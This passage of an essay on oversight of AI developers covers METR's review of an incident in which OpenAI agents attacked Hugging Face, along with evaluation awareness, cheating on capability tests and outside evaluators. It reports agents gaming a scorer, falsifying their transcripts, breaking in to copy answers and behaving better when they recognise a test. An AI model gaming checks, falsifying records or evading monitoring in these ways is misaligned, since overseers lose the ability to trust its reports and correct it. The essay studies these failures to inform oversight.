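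METR therefore left much of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacking agent's action without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5 percent of the attacking agents. METR noticed no lies in their analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught them. This is a mild version of the problem Kolt raised about using AI systems to monitor a guardian, since the monitors can have the same faults as the guardian.

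METR thought that careful people with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but it could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI readers. A company or government that wants its records to be useful has to pay for both storing and reading them, and somebody who understands them has to be able to stop the work. At OpenAI, people had seen the agents' messages by late May, but on July 6 the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't understand their significance.

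The investigators checked whether they had most of the records by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. The result suggested that the agents in their collection had written well over 95 percent of the messages, though parts of many transcripts were missing. Overseers of a secret agency could use the same method, for example by choosing payments at random and asking for the files that explain them.

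Records are also less useful if the agent can change them. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were trying to cheat. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify or erase the evidence. METR believes OpenAI had no such check. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of which appeared to be small, obvious experiments. METR saw no agent successfully edit the original transcripts afterwards, but couldn't rule it out.

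Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Their target was the scorer, which makes the behavior less sinister, but a falsified record can still mislead a human reader. Prat's analyst hid her opinion because she knew her boss would read it, and the agents likewise had a reason to tamper with their records, since they expected them to be read.

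The incident also shows a limit to replaying decisions, one of the remedies proposed for a guardian. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model that drove the attack, and restricted access to it. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant METR couldn't run the model to find out what it would have done in other circumstances.

### Tests that a model can recognize or cheat

Simulated threats show how an AI system normally behaves only if it behaves the same way during the test. Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. They also found evidence that models misbehaved less when they thought they were in a test.

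A model's ability to recognize tests can distort their results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the tests it doesn't recognize as tests and 2 percent of those it does. If it recognizes 2 percent of tests, the measured rate of misbehavior is about 9.8 percent. If it recognizes 20.6 percent, the measured rate falls to about 8.4 percent, and at 90 percent it falls to 2.8 percent, although the model behaves no better in real use.

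Researchers usually detect this awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, so they may miss cases where a model recognizes a test but does not write that down. Human guards usually need somebody to warn them of an exercise, but a model may be able to tell from the task itself that it is being tested.

Recognizing a test can improve a model's conduct if the model expects good conduct to be rewarded, but may lead it to cheat if it expects a reward for the right answer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being scored, and METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

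Training can strengthen that habit. Axios reports that OpenAI found some agents received rewards after exploiting faults in their environment. One agent, assigned to recreate a program, broke in to see the original, copied the answer and earned a reward for completing the task. Rewarding what developers can measure carries this danger, and a guardian's developers would face it too.

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup, so the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating.

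| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It instead used other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the general trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR first had to decide what counted as a success, whereas a tester who plants a fake bomb knows whether the screener found it.

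METR was still somewhat reassured by the model's visible faults. OpenAI had caught the model cheating and hiding misconduct, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection.

Simple arithmetic supports part of the argument that good behavior can be cause for alarm. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that new training has made a model well behaved, a 20 percent chance that it still misbehaves openly, and a 10 percent chance that it misbehaves in ways the tests can't detect. A clean test rules out open misbehavior, which raises the chance of hidden misbehavior from 10 to 12.5 percent but lowers the chance of any misbehavior from 30 to 12.5 percent. The clean test is good news overall, but more of the same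 tests won't find any misbehavior that may remain.

### Claims of averted harm

Developers also report harm they have prevented, which is closer to what a guardian would report. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government. It said the group had used its Claude model to do most of the work of trying to break into about thirty organizations, and had succeeded with a few. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the victims it had identified.

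Outside security researchers could verify little of this. Some complained that Anthropic had left out technical details, such as the network addresses the attackers used, which defenders normally share so that others can look for the same attackers. Without those details, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account of who the attackers were and how much of the work Claude had done.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold those details, including the victims' privacy. The announcement advertised Claude's abilities and the company's vigilance, but it also revealed that spies had used Claude to break into organizations, so Anthropic probably didn't invent the whole story. Anthropic still decided what its judges could see, which is Sagar's gatekeeper problem. Even its complete records couldn't show what the spies would have achieved if it hadn't closed their accounts. The spies might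 also have switched to another company's model.

Software flaws are easier to check, because the people checking don't have to trust whoever found them. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, cites release notes in which JFrog, the company that made OpenAI's shared system, credits OpenAI with finding eight separate flaws. A software maker has its own reasons to check such a report before changing its product. Other specialists can then compare the old and new versions to see whether the flaw existed and whether the repair works.

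Others can confirm that a repaired flaw was dangerous, but they can't learn whether anyone would have used it. The same would be true of the dangerous virus that a guardian might show to independent scientists before destroying it.

A developer could also inflate its record by reporting many trivial flaws, much as the Commerce Department's unit kept hundreds of pointless cases open. A count of flaws also doesn't show how the developer found them. OpenAI told JFrog about one flaw on July 6, after OpenAI's agents had used the flaw to take control of the system.

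### What METR could investigate

METR's August investigation is the most detailed outside review of any of these incidents, and METR took no payment for it. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a much larger set from a broader search. As a result, METR significantly expanded and revised its findings. Anderson's review of British surveillance relied on case studies that the agencies had chosen. METR's experience suggests that asking to see the other cases is worthwhile.

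The two sides had agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The investigation didn't cover the messages in May, the break-in at OpenAI itself, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or whether its planned repairs would work. METR therefore didn't check OpenAI's explanation of why it had missed the warnings. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should also trace the agents' behavior to its causes in training and test the proposed remedies, which could take weeks or months.

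OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR could say whether it thought a removal mattered, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced some decisions during drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions. Unlike the Gujarat auditors, who depended on the plants for their fees, METR didn't depend on OpenAI for a fee, but it needed OpenAI's permission to enter.

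### Evaluators inside the companies

The findings from a single visit can also go out of date quickly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers, including OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The assessment period ended on March 16, about eight weeks before OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident either, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

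In September Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. On September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to use outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic started first. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on October 15, said that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its assessments. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The table compares one arrangement at each company, using details from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

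| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Substantive talks with staff who are not on an approved list require telling OpenAI first |
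| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |

OpenAI's program drew more criticism. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, welcomed the program and the choice of evaluators but concluded that the program didn't meet Altman's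 promise.

The limits on talking to staff matter because abuse in secret agencies is often exposed by employees. An OpenAI employee who approaches Apollo without being on the approved list can't discuss anything substantive until OpenAI knows. This resembles the American rule that an intelligence employee whose complaint has been rejected must get instructions from the agency head before taking it to Congress.

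Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Members of congressional intelligence committees often can't tell the public even about a refusal. Citizens can learn more from a refusal that an informed outsider thinks is important than from an agency's general silence.

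Other arrangements give the evaluators less independence. Reuters reports that SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also paying Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide notes that evaluators had published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In every case, the company chose its evaluators, whereas the regulator in the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random.

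Evaluators with good access can still find problems. In an earlier pilot, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the repairs.

State governments may learn more, because they don't need an invitation. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident. In November California sued the company, claiming the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". California still has to prove its case, but a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents that an invited evaluator could only ask for.
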